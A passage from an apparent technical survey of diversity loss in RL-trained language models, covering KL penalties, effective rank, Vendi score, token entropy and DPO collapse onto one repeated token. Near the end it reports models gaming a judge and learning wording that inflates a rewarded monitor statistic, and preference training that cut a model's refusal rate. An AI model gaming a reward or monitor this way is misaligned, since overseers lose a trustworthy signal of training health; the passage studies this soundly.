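With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy would give the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 tries. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that teams often set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a weak penalty can nearly eliminate answers that people would consider equally good.

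In RLVR, correct answers usually all get a reward of 1. The exponential is then the same for each of them, so the optimal policy makes wrong answers less likely but keeps the reference model's odds between correct ones, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model was 15 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the optimal policy is too.

Real runs can end up narrower than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, so the rest must have settled on 2. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards it never gives the higher probability to the answer that was less likely under the reference model.

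A simplified calculation shows how learning can widen a gap that the optimum would preserve. Suppose a model answers 1 with probability 0.3, answers 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes something invalid. Either valid answer earns a reward of 1, and invalid answers earn 0. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer, the basic policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The mean is 0.4, so the score for 1 rises at a rate of 0.18 and the score for 2 at only 0.06. The ratio between their probabilities keeps growing until invalid answers have disappeared. A KL penalty would pull the odds back towards three to one, but only weakly if $\beta$ is small.

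Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the optimum to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Those probabilities do stay above zero, but in a sample of 16 answers, a probability of $10^{-43}$ is indistinguishable from zero.

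Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of varied answers to the direction of the KL divergence that RL implicitly minimises. This divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, which lets the policy ignore some of the answers it should cover. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model flexible enough to match the target can cover several kinds of answer with either direction of the divergence. In their analysis, the size of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction.

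Their own remedy raises the reward of answers that are above a quality threshold but unlikely under the reference model, by just enough to make all answers above the threshold equally probable at the optimum. In the number task, many of the corrected runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

They also tested the correction on open-ended questions with Qwen3-1.7B, where scores for variety moved in different directions, so any one of them alone could be misleading. After ordinary GRPO, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while the score based on embeddings fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of answers that served distinct purposes hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

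None of these formulas includes hidden states. The last layer computes token scores from the hidden state, and these scores equal the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a constant. Multiplying that layer's weights by 5 therefore turns odds of 3 to 1 between two tokens into 243 to 1 without changing any hidden states. Training normally adjusts every layer, so hidden states may also become less varied as the answers do, but this has to be measured.

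### Effective rank through the stages of Tülu 3.1

Li and colleagues made such measurements on Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 and trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily through the first two stages, then fell steadily during RLVR.

Li and colleagues took the hidden states from the fixed set of FineWeb passages they used in all their experiments, not from the model's answers, so the changes in rank reflect changes in the network. However, they tested behaviour on competition mathematics, so the two measurements describe the model on very different material.

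For that test, Li and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set from American school competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO model on pass@16 but worse on pass@256. An intermediate RLVR checkpoint also did better than the final one on pass@256. They interpret this as a loss of exploration and suggest that a higher effective rank makes it easier to search for solutions.

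Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team, describe the same reversal, with pass@k falling as pass@1 rises, as a frequent problem in RLVR. But pass@256 is an indirect measure of variety and depends heavily on rare successes. If only one of the 512 answers to a problem is correct, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is 50%, because a random half of the answers has an even chance of including it. The estimated pass@16 is only 3%. With no correct answer, both would be zero, so one lucky guess can noticeably change pass@256.

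The evidence comes from a single training recipe. Li and colleagues do not state how many RLVR checkpoints they measured or whether they repeated the run. They describe their findings as primarily correlational, and two quantities that decline steadily over one run will correlate even if neither affects the other. The number of training steps would have tracked the loss of pass@256 just as well.

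Li and colleagues also did not establish whether effective rank fell before pass@256. Both fell during the same RLVR run, with effective rank declining throughout, but they did not identify the step at which pass@256 began to fall. They did not set a threshold on effective rank that would have raised an alarm before that step, or compare effective rank with token entropy or KL divergence from the starting model.

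### Falling rank and better accuracy

An alarm based on falling rank would also have triggered while the model was improving at its task. In the Tülu run, results at 16 attempts improved as rank fell, and most people's use of a model is closer to 16 attempts than to 256. A team that stopped the run when rank first fell would have lost that improvement.

Pretraining gives a stronger example. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, effective rank collapsed early, rose for a long period and then fell again. During the rise, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions that requires the model to use longer context, came during the later fall. Li and colleagues suggest that this fall helps a model to generalise.

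They also found that lower effective rank went with higher accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The correlation across each of six models' checkpoints ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. Effective rank can therefore fall during healthy training, but these correlations do not show that the contraction caused the gains, since accuracy generally improves as pretraining continues.

A rising rank is not always a good sign either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one of two sets of conversations. Later pretraining checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but the choice of fine-tuning data affected their behaviour more than it affected that of earlier checkpoints. Their loss on conversations from the set they weren't fine-tuned on also stopped improving or got slightly worse.

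The contrast is sharper still with Dierking and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO made models settle on one side of a question. In Tülu, effective rank rose during both stages. The studies used different models and training data, and Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided data, so the results do not contradict each other. But they give no reason to assume that a method that raises effective rank on web text will also keep a model's answers varied.

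Losing enough directions destroys ability, as Li and colleagues' experiment on OLMo-2-7B showed. In Pythia-1B, an older open model, keeping only the ten largest directions cut accuracy on SciQ from 0.838 to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Keeping the 50 largest raised it only to 0.318.

The experiment provides little evidence about RLVR, because deleting every direction beyond the tenth is far more drastic than shifting some variance from small directions to large ones. It also tested whether the model could still choose the right option, and a model can keep choosing correctly even as its answers become less varied.

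### The Vendi score and the spectrum of sampled answers

A spectrum can measure variety directly if it comes from the answers. The Vendi score expresses the variety of a set of $n$ items as an effective number of different items. It uses a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, with every item's similarity to itself equal to 1. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

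$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \mu_i\ln\mu_i\Big)$$

Suppose the items are answers to a prompt, and an embedding model turns each one into a unit vector. With a linear kernel, the similarity of two answers is the dot product of their vectors, which equals their cosine similarity because the vectors have length one. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, the similarity matrix is $K=XX^\top$.

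The matrix $X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings computed without subtracting the mean. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K/n$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $\mu>0$, then multiplying both sides of $\frac{1}{n}XX^\top u=\mu u$ by $X^\top$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}X^\top X\,(X^\top u)=\mu\,(X^\top u)$$

so $X^\top u$ is an eigenvector of the other matrix with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in reverse. The eigenvalues add up to 1, because each of the $n$ entries on the diagonal of $K/n$ is $1/n$, so they are already the shares $p_i$ in the formula for effective rank. The Vendi score is therefore exactly the effective rank of the uncentred embeddings, in the version that uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

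The score ranges from 1, when all 16 answers are identical, to 16, when no two have any similarity. If the answers are two texts with no similarity, each repeated eight times, the score is 2. With a 15-to-1 split, it falls to 1.26. The score therefore drops as a model comes to favour one answer, even before the other disappears.

Centring the embeddings would break this connection. Suppose 16 answers are near-copies, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between every pair. Their Vendi score is 1.08, which correctly indicates almost no variety. Subtracting the mean removes what the answers share and leaves only their tiny differences, which are spread evenly over 15 directions. The centred effective rank is therefore 15, close to the highest possible value for 16 answers. Li and colleagues' formula assumes centred hidden states, so applying it unchanged to sampled answers would not give the Vendi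 score.

The answers also need to be grouped by prompt. If a model gave each of 500 prompts its own fixed answer, with no similarity between answers, the Vendi score of the whole set would be 500, but the score for repeated answers to any single prompt would be 1. Averaging the per-prompt scores corresponds to Kirk and colleagues' per-input diversity, and computing the score on one answer per prompt corresponds to their across-input diversity.

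GRPO already samples a group of answers to every prompt, so computing their Vendi score only requires embedding them and finding the eigenvalues of a small matrix. The embedding model should stay frozen, like the model copy that Tang and Yang used. Lee and colleagues found that rewording a solution can move its embedding more than changing the approach does, so a model could keep a high Vendi score while its solutions converged on one method.

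A drop in this score during training is the loss of variety itself, as far as the embeddings capture it, so it cannot serve as an early warning. Effective rank on fixed test text could in principle fall earlier, because it depends on the network and not on the answers sampled so far. Testing this would require computing both measures at closely spaced checkpoints over many runs, including some in which the answers stayed varied.

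## Effective rank and token entropy during reasoning training

Training software already logs token entropy at every step of an RLVR run, so effective rank is worth measuring only if it adds information or gives the same information sooner. Researchers understand fairly well why entropy falls but disagree about how much one can infer from the fall. Several teams have looked in the hidden states for a better sign of whether a model is still exploring.

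### Why entropy falls

Let $z(v)$ be the model's score, or logit, for a possible next token $v$, and $\pi(v)$ the token's probability. If an update changes the scores by small amounts $\Delta z(v)$, entropy at that position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a short proof. Write $\dot\ell(v)$ for the rate at which $\log\pi(v)$ changes. Differentiating the entropy gives

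$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\sum_v \pi(v)\,\dot\ell(v)\,\big(1+\log\pi(v)\big)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\dot\ell\big)$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of $\dot\ell$ zero. Scores and log-probabilities differ only by a constant shared by all tokens, so either gives the same covariance.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising the score of the likelier token by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022, and raising the other token's score by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount. Whether entropy falls or rises therefore depends on whether training favours tokens the model already prefers.

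According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), policy-gradient training changes a token's score in proportion to its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

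*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the covariance over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a small fraction of tokens accounted for most of the total. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that restrain only such tokens. Clip-Cov clips their updates, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. They report average gains over ordinary GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

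The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO also affects token entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that clipping updates with a positive advantage lowers entropy, while clipping those with a negative advantage raises it. The upper limit may lower entropy because it holds back rare tokens but leaves common ones free to grow. With a 20% limit, for example, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Since entropy depends on the clipping limits as well as the rewards, an alarm threshold from one training recipe may not suit another.

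Tests of the covariance formula seem to conflict. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between the covariance terms and the actual change in entropy. They suspect this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The formula predicted the right direction of change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

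Jin and colleagues computed the covariance using the advantages, which predict how the scores should change, whereas Yu and colleagues used the actual changes in score between the two checkpoints. Yu and colleagues' result therefore supports the calculus but doesn't show that advantages drive the decline. Their covariance also can't forecast the decline, because computing it requires the later checkpoint, whose entropy a team could measure directly.

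### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

At zero entropy, performance reaches a ceiling of $b-a$. The formula also fits the two percentages. If entropy starts at 0.3 and falls by 73% to 0.081, the share of the possible gain already made is

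$$\frac{e^{0.3}-e^{0.081}}{e^{0.3}-1}\approx 0.76$$

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the formula, but only for a learning rate that shrinks exponentially and a target policy that earns full reward.

In these runs, most of the improvement came during a steep early fall in entropy, so an alarm based on that fall would have stopped training while the model was still improving. A team could still fit the curve to the early steps to estimate where performance will level off if nobody adjusts the run, but this doesn't predict when a model will start to get worse.

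The relation becomes much weaker when the training method varies. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six objectives: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO. EP-GRPO adjusts the advantages using entropy, and GTPO restrains growth in entropy. The results for the smaller model were:

| Training | MATH500 accuracy, one answer | MATH500 pass@64 | Approaches retained |
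|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The last column compares the effective number of different approaches among valid correct solutions with the number before training.

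Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy across these models. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, yet the model solved 61.0% of the problems, far more than before training. The larger GTPO model solved 71.0%, up from 36.0%.

The smaller models are a weak test of whether entropy tracks accuracy, however. Their accuracies span only 4.4 points, and chance alone would move a score on 500 problems by about 2 points. Yu and colleagues also ran each setting only once. At 7 billion parameters, accuracies ranged more widely, from 68.6% to 77.2%, and their order still did not follow entropy.

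In the other columns, however, GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest approaches at both sizes. The near-zero entropy may therefore have been a sign of a real loss of variety that did not show up in single-answer accuracy. The pass@64 figures come from the end of training, so they cannot show whether entropy fell before variety did.

Part of the problem is that average entropy mixes correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers had higher token entropy in all 12 trained and untrained models that Yu and colleagues compared. When they restricted the comparison to the same questions, the difference remained clear in 10 of the 12. If incorrect answers average 0.6 and correct ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.39, even though neither kind of answer has become more predictable. Logging the two averages separately would take almost no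 extra work, because the software already records which answers earned a reward.

One run, of the larger Clip-Cov model, failed outright between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues say these changes coincided, and recommend reading entropy together with answer length, the spread of rewards and whether answers finish properly.

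Verma similarly advises reading entropy alongside validation results, after using Clip-Cov in several families of runs. One run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. Another run that used Clip-Cov did well at first, but its answer length later collapsed. In a third family, low entropy accompanied productive learning.

### Low entropy before RL begins

Entropy has worked better as a test of the starting model. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (ICML 2026), Aphale and Liu studied how the length of supervised fine-tuning affects later RL. They fine-tuned two coding models for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained the checkpoints with GRPO, using three random seeds.

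For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, more supervised training led to worse results after RL, with the best pass@10 during GRPO falling steadily from 0.806 to 0.481. This outcome had a correlation of +0.69 with entropy before RL and −0.75 with pass@1 before RL, so checkpoints with lower entropy or higher pass@1 tended to do worse. A team that started from the highest-scoring checkpoint, as is usual, could therefore have picked the worst one.

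Aphale and Liu trace the problem to the learning signal. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and GRPO samples $g$ answers, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

This approaches zero as $p$ does, and the policy gradient approaches zero with it. For groups of eight, they set the danger threshold at $p=0.083$, where about half of all groups contain no correct answer because $(1-0.083)^8\approx 0.5$. The more heavily tuned Qwen checkpoints fell below the threshold. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B stayed at least 4.2 times above it, and RL improved pass@10 for every one of its checkpoints.

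Average pass@1 can hide this danger. A model that always solves some prompts and never solves others may have a good average but learn nothing from either group, because when all answers to a prompt get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero.

Aphale and Liu turned the finding into a two-stage screen. The first stage rejects low-entropy checkpoints before any RL. The second checks the run at step 150 of 400, and stopping a bad run there saves 62.5% of the compute. Using the screen to choose a starting point raised pass@10 by 0.090. Neither KL regularisation nor label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence during supervised training, removed the effect.

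This forecast is available before the outcome, but other measures may provide it with less work than entropy. The average result worsened steadily with more supervised training, so a team could have ranked the Qwen checkpoints by the number of passes through the data, without any extra computation. The success rate on the training prompts also separated the two models correctly, and a team can estimate it from a modest number of sampled answers. Effective rank would have to improve on entropy, the number of passes and the success rate to be worth using for this forecast.

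### When entropy and effective rank part

Entropy depends on the gaps between token scores, whereas effective rank depends on how variance is spread across directions. If a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73, and the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.58 nats. Multiplying both scores by five raises the probability to 0.993 and cuts the entropy to 0.04 nats.

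Scaling up the output layer's weights can lower token entropy without changing the hidden states. If every hidden state instead became five times as long, each eigenvalue would grow by a factor of 25, but its share of the variance would not change. Effective rank, the participation ratio and stable rank would therefore stay the same even if token entropy fell almost to zero.

In most current language models, however, longer hidden states cannot have this effect, because a final normalisation step rescales each one to a fixed length before the output layer. This step then multiplies each activation by a learned gain. The output layer's scores can still grow if training enlarges these gains or the output weights. Lowering the sampling temperature also scales up the scores, but the team chooses that setting.

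Many teams train only small matrices added to the attention and feed-forward layers, and keep the output weights and gains frozen. Token entropy can then fall only if the hidden states change direction, and whether effective rank also falls depends on how their directions change.

In an example, each hidden state is a vector of length 1 with 100 activations. A component of 0.1 along the direction that separates two tokens gives a score gap of 1, so a gap of 5 requires a component of 0.5. Half the prompts favour one token and half the other, so the component is positive for half of them and negative for the rest. The remainder of each vector varies evenly over the other 99 directions. As the gap grows from 1 to 5, the component's share of the variance rises from 1% to 25%, and effective rank falls from 100 to 55.

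If the model favours the same token on every prompt, the component is the same for all prompts, and centring removes it. Effective rank then stays at 99 while entropy falls just as far. The centred spectrum therefore doesn't reveal the worse of the two failures, in which the model gives the same response to everything. Without centring, effective rank would drop from 100 to 55 in both cases, which would reveal both failures but not distinguish them.

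### Effective rank along an answer

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* that exploration is better measured from hidden states than from token entropy. In their view, token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token but captures little of how an argument develops over many tokens. It also makes exploration and exploitation look like opposites, since a model cannot be both more and less certain of its next token.

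Huang and colleagues compute effective rank from the hidden states of the answer's tokens and use it to measure exploration. The rank's velocity is a smoothed difference between successive values as the answer grows, and its acceleration is the difference between successive velocities. Without smoothing, an answer whose effective rank is 20 after 100 tokens, 32 after 200 and 40 after 300 has velocities of 12 and 8 and an acceleration of −4. They interpret velocity as exploitation, meaning how quickly the model gains information by pursuing its line of reasoning.

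Rank and velocity had a correlation near zero, from which the paper concludes that training can improve exploration and exploitation together. The correlation shows that the two metrics are not redundant, but not that rank measures exploration or that velocity measures exploitation. An answer that wandered through unrelated topics could score well on both.

Their training method, VERL (Velocity-Exploiting Rank Learning), adds a term rewarding effective rank and velocity to each answer's advantage, and uses acceleration to adjust the balance between the two. Huang and colleagues tested VERL with GRPO and PPO on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, on questions from the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance examination.

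Huang and colleagues tracked the statistics during ordinary GRPO training, without VERL. Velocity rose over the run. High rank or high velocity sometimes accompanied wrong answers, while acceleration consistently separated correct answers from incorrect ones. When they computed the statistics across the whole dataset, all three rose with the validation score. Effective rank kept rising late in training, after the ordinary rank had levelled off.

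Li and colleagues saw the opposite in Tülu 3.1, where effective rank fell during RLVR as pass@16 improved. They fed every checkpoint the same web passages, whereas Huang and colleagues used hidden states from the models' own answers. If a model learned to write longer and more varied solutions, its effective rank could rise when measured on its own answers and fall when measured on the web passages. Longer answers alone could also raise the rank.

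Effective rank did not give a warning in either study. Huang and colleagues use acceleration to guide the reward for an answer, not to forecast a failure of the run, although they call it a predictive signal. They report that rank and validation scores rise together and that rewarding the statistics improves accuracy, but they did not test whether rank starts to fall before entropy or accuracy does.

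### Dynamic spectral dispersion

In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call entropy collapse a superficial symptom of rigidity in the computations that produce the text. If they are right, a measure of that rigidity might change before entropy does.

Their measure concerns how one hidden state leads to the next, which effective rank ignores. Zhang and colleagues pass each last-layer hidden state $x_t$ through a small learned function $g$, and fit the matrix $K$ that best predicts each result from the one before:

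$$g(x_{t+1})\approx K\,g(x_t)$$

The idea comes from Koopman operator theory, which describes a complicated process as a linear one in a suitable set of features. Each eigenvalue of $K$ belongs to a pattern in the hidden states. The pattern fades from token to token if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, persists if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. Dynamic spectral dispersion (DSD) is the variance of these magnitudes. For example, four magnitudes of 0.9 have a DSD of 0, while magnitudes of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 have one of about 0.11.

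Zhang and colleagues fit the function $g$ to answers from the initial model and freeze it so that later measurements are comparable. During training, ReLaX rewards high DSD only in answers with a positive advantage and applies a KL penalty only to answers whose DSD exceeds a threshold.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ReLaX averaged 43.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.8% when trained with ordinary GRPO. The version specialised in mathematics averaged 49.1% with ReLaX and 37.6% with GRPO. Models that also process images improved too.

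Under ordinary GRPO, DSD and entropy both dropped rapidly within the first 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues did not measure a delay between the two drops, so the training curves do not support the claim that rigidity comes first.

The two signals diverged in some cases. KL-Cov, which restrains the tokens that reduce entropy most, did not stop DSD from falling in a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, but it still performed modestly better than GRPO. Adding a direct entropy bonus raised both entropy and DSD but made the model perform worse, so a high DSD does not guarantee that training is going well.

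Strengthening the DSD reward raised entropy, but performance was best at a setting of 0.1. At 0.3 it was barely better than GRPO, and at 1.0 the reward harmed performance. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded dispersion in all answers, including wrong ones, training collapsed and the model ended up worse than before RL. ReLaX works by encouraging moderate dispersion in correct answers, so a monitor that treated higher values as safer would have classed some of the worst settings as safe.

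### Stable rank as the whole reward

Tang and Yang went further in SR-GRPO by making stable rank the only reward, apart from a KL penalty. They computed each answer's stable rank with the frozen original model, and the training used no correct solutions or human preferences.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 28.0% to 32.4%, compared with 27.3% after training with a learned reward model. More than half of that gain comes from AIME, where the score rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, or from one to four correct answers out of 30. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 58.5% to 64.7%.

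A simpler reward, which needs no spectral calculation, came close on the second model. It favours answers to which the model itself assigns a high probability, and it reached 63.8% there but only 29.1% on the Qwen model. The 63.8% result also fits poorly with the idea that confidence is a danger sign, since this reward pushes the model towards text that was already likely.

Tang and Yang found that stable rank favours coherent and concise answers, which makes it a plausible measure of writing quality. They never tested whether stable rank declines before entropy or accuracy does. Their experiments could not have answered this for the trained model's own hidden states, because they measured only the frozen model's hidden states.

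### Why a rewarded statistic stops being an independent monitor

Adding effective rank to the reward can make it unreliable as a monitor, because its value may then depend on more than the health of the run. Suppose that in ordinary runs effective rank falls below 30 before answers lose their variety. If a team adds effective rank to the reward and it stays at 50, the model may have kept its variety, or it may have learned to write answers that raise the rank for some other reason. The reading alone can't distinguish the two cases. The threshold of 30 also no longer has any evidence behind it, because it came from runs that didn't reward effective rank.

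VERL and ReLaX both train the policy in ways that raise a statistic of its own hidden states, so a high value afterwards shows that the optimisation worked. SR-GRPO measures stable rank in a frozen model, so the policy can't raise it by changing its own hidden states. But the policy still controls the text and can learn whatever wording gives the frozen model a high stable rank. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut when a model learned to write solutions that only the judge used in training classified as different.

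Steady entropy is also no longer evidence that training is going well if a team holds entropy up with a bonus or a method such as Clip-Cov. The large Clip-Cov run fell to 0.2% accuracy even though the method is designed to control entropy.

A team that wants to reward one of these statistics needs a different measurement for its alarm, preferably one of behaviour, such as accuracy on held-out problems or the number of distinct approaches among correct solutions. Effective rank on fixed test text, measured at a layer the reward does not use, would be less directly affected by the reward than the rewarded statistic. It would not be fully independent, because the layers are trained together and a change that satisfies the reward at one layer can alter the spectrum at another. The team would have to recalibrate the alarm's threshold on runs trained with the new reward, including some that failed.

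## Preference-tuned models that collapse onto a single token

After preference training, a model can answer every prompt by repeating a single token, even though it still ranks answers correctly. The clearest cases come from offline training, which uses a fixed set of ranked answers, as DPO does. In these cases, the hidden states change in a way that a centred spectrum cannot detect.

### Likelihood displacement

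Preference losses depend on the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, so the loss can improve while both log-probabilities fall. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −20 to −30 and the rejected answer's falls from −22 to −50. The margin grows from 2 to 20, but the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer.

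In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers with a similar meaning, but that probability can go to the opposite answer. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

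The effect is strongest when the two answers have similar hidden states. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, Razin and colleagues score each pair by

$$S^+\cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals. The score doesn't require a spectrum, and a team can compute it with the starting model before training. It identifies risky data but does not indicate when a run will fail.

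### A driving model that repeated one token

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied a more extreme outcome. (They are not the team that measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1.) They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Each response's score was its average log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

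The loss is lower when the model scores each response above those ranked below it. With two responses, it reduces to $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s^+-s^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scale factor.

On 600 unseen lists, the trained model scored the best response highest 99.5% of the time. But within 504 steps, 89% of the probability it had taken from other tokens had gone to a single rare token, "textt". Its text degenerated in 96% of samples, almost always into repetitions of that token.

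Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed when trained for up to six times the original length. Twelve settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B each cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Two of the three models that didn't collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, were trained for no more than three times the original length, so they might have collapsed with more training. Two more Llama-2 runs with different random seeds ended on the same token as the first.

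### A shift that the ranking loss barely registers

To find the cause, the researchers ran the original and trained models on the same rejected responses and subtracted one set of final hidden states from the other. They call the average difference, a vector $b$, the common-mode offset. It was nearly the same for every prompt, with a median cosine above 0.97 between the offsets of individual responses and their overall mean. Preferred responses had shifted in much the same direction as rejected ones, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996.

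If $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, adding $b$ to the final hidden state changes the logits to

$$W(h_t+b)=Wh_t+Wb$$

so a shared shift adds the same fixed bonus to a token's logit at every position. Suppose a rare token starts with probability $e^{-20}$ everywhere and the shift adds 30 to its logit alone. Its probability rises to 99.995%. The log-probability of every other token falls by

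$$\ln\left(1-e^{-20}+e^{10}\right)\approx 10.00$$

Both responses therefore lose 10 nats per token, and the margin between them stays the same. A loss based only on differences would not change, even though the model had stopped producing normal text.

Real shifts change many logits at once, so the two losses are not exactly equal. In four collapsed runs, adding the measured shift to the original model lowered each score by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7. The loss constrains a small shared shift mainly along one direction, and the trained shifts were nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of at most 0.16.

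A weak constraint can let the shift persist, but it doesn't explain why the shift grows. The loss lowers the probability of rejected responses, and the model can do this by moving that probability to an unrelated token. Because the network uses the same weights at every position and for both preferred and rejected responses, an update that changes the hidden states of one also tends to change those of the other.

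### Adding, isolating and hiding the shift

Four interventions tested whether the shift causes the collapse. The first split each change in the hidden states into the shared shift and the remainder specific to that position. Adding only the shift to the original model made the dominant token the top choice at nearly every position of the rejected responses, while adding only the remainder rarely did.

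They then added the shift to the original model while it generated text. This made the dominant token take over on every held-out prompt, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. When they removed the part of the shift that pointed towards the dominant token, the model still collapsed, but onto a different token.

For the third test, they subtracted the shift from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses. Moving probability to one token then no longer lowered those scores, and the Llama-2 driving model did not collapse. But preventing the collapse did not always preserve quality. On UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers to general prompts, a public reward model scored the answers of a model trained this way higher than the original model's on only 20% of prompts.

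Subtracting half of $Wb$ from the logits of the collapsed driving model reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. The model wrote normal text again but still did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

These tests are strong evidence that the shift produces the dominant token. The shift is also close to the output, because adding a vector to the final hidden state adds a fixed number to each token's logit. If training leaves $W$ unchanged, a team could compute these numbers by averaging the change in logits on a fixed text, without recording hidden states.

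### Why textbook DPO was spared

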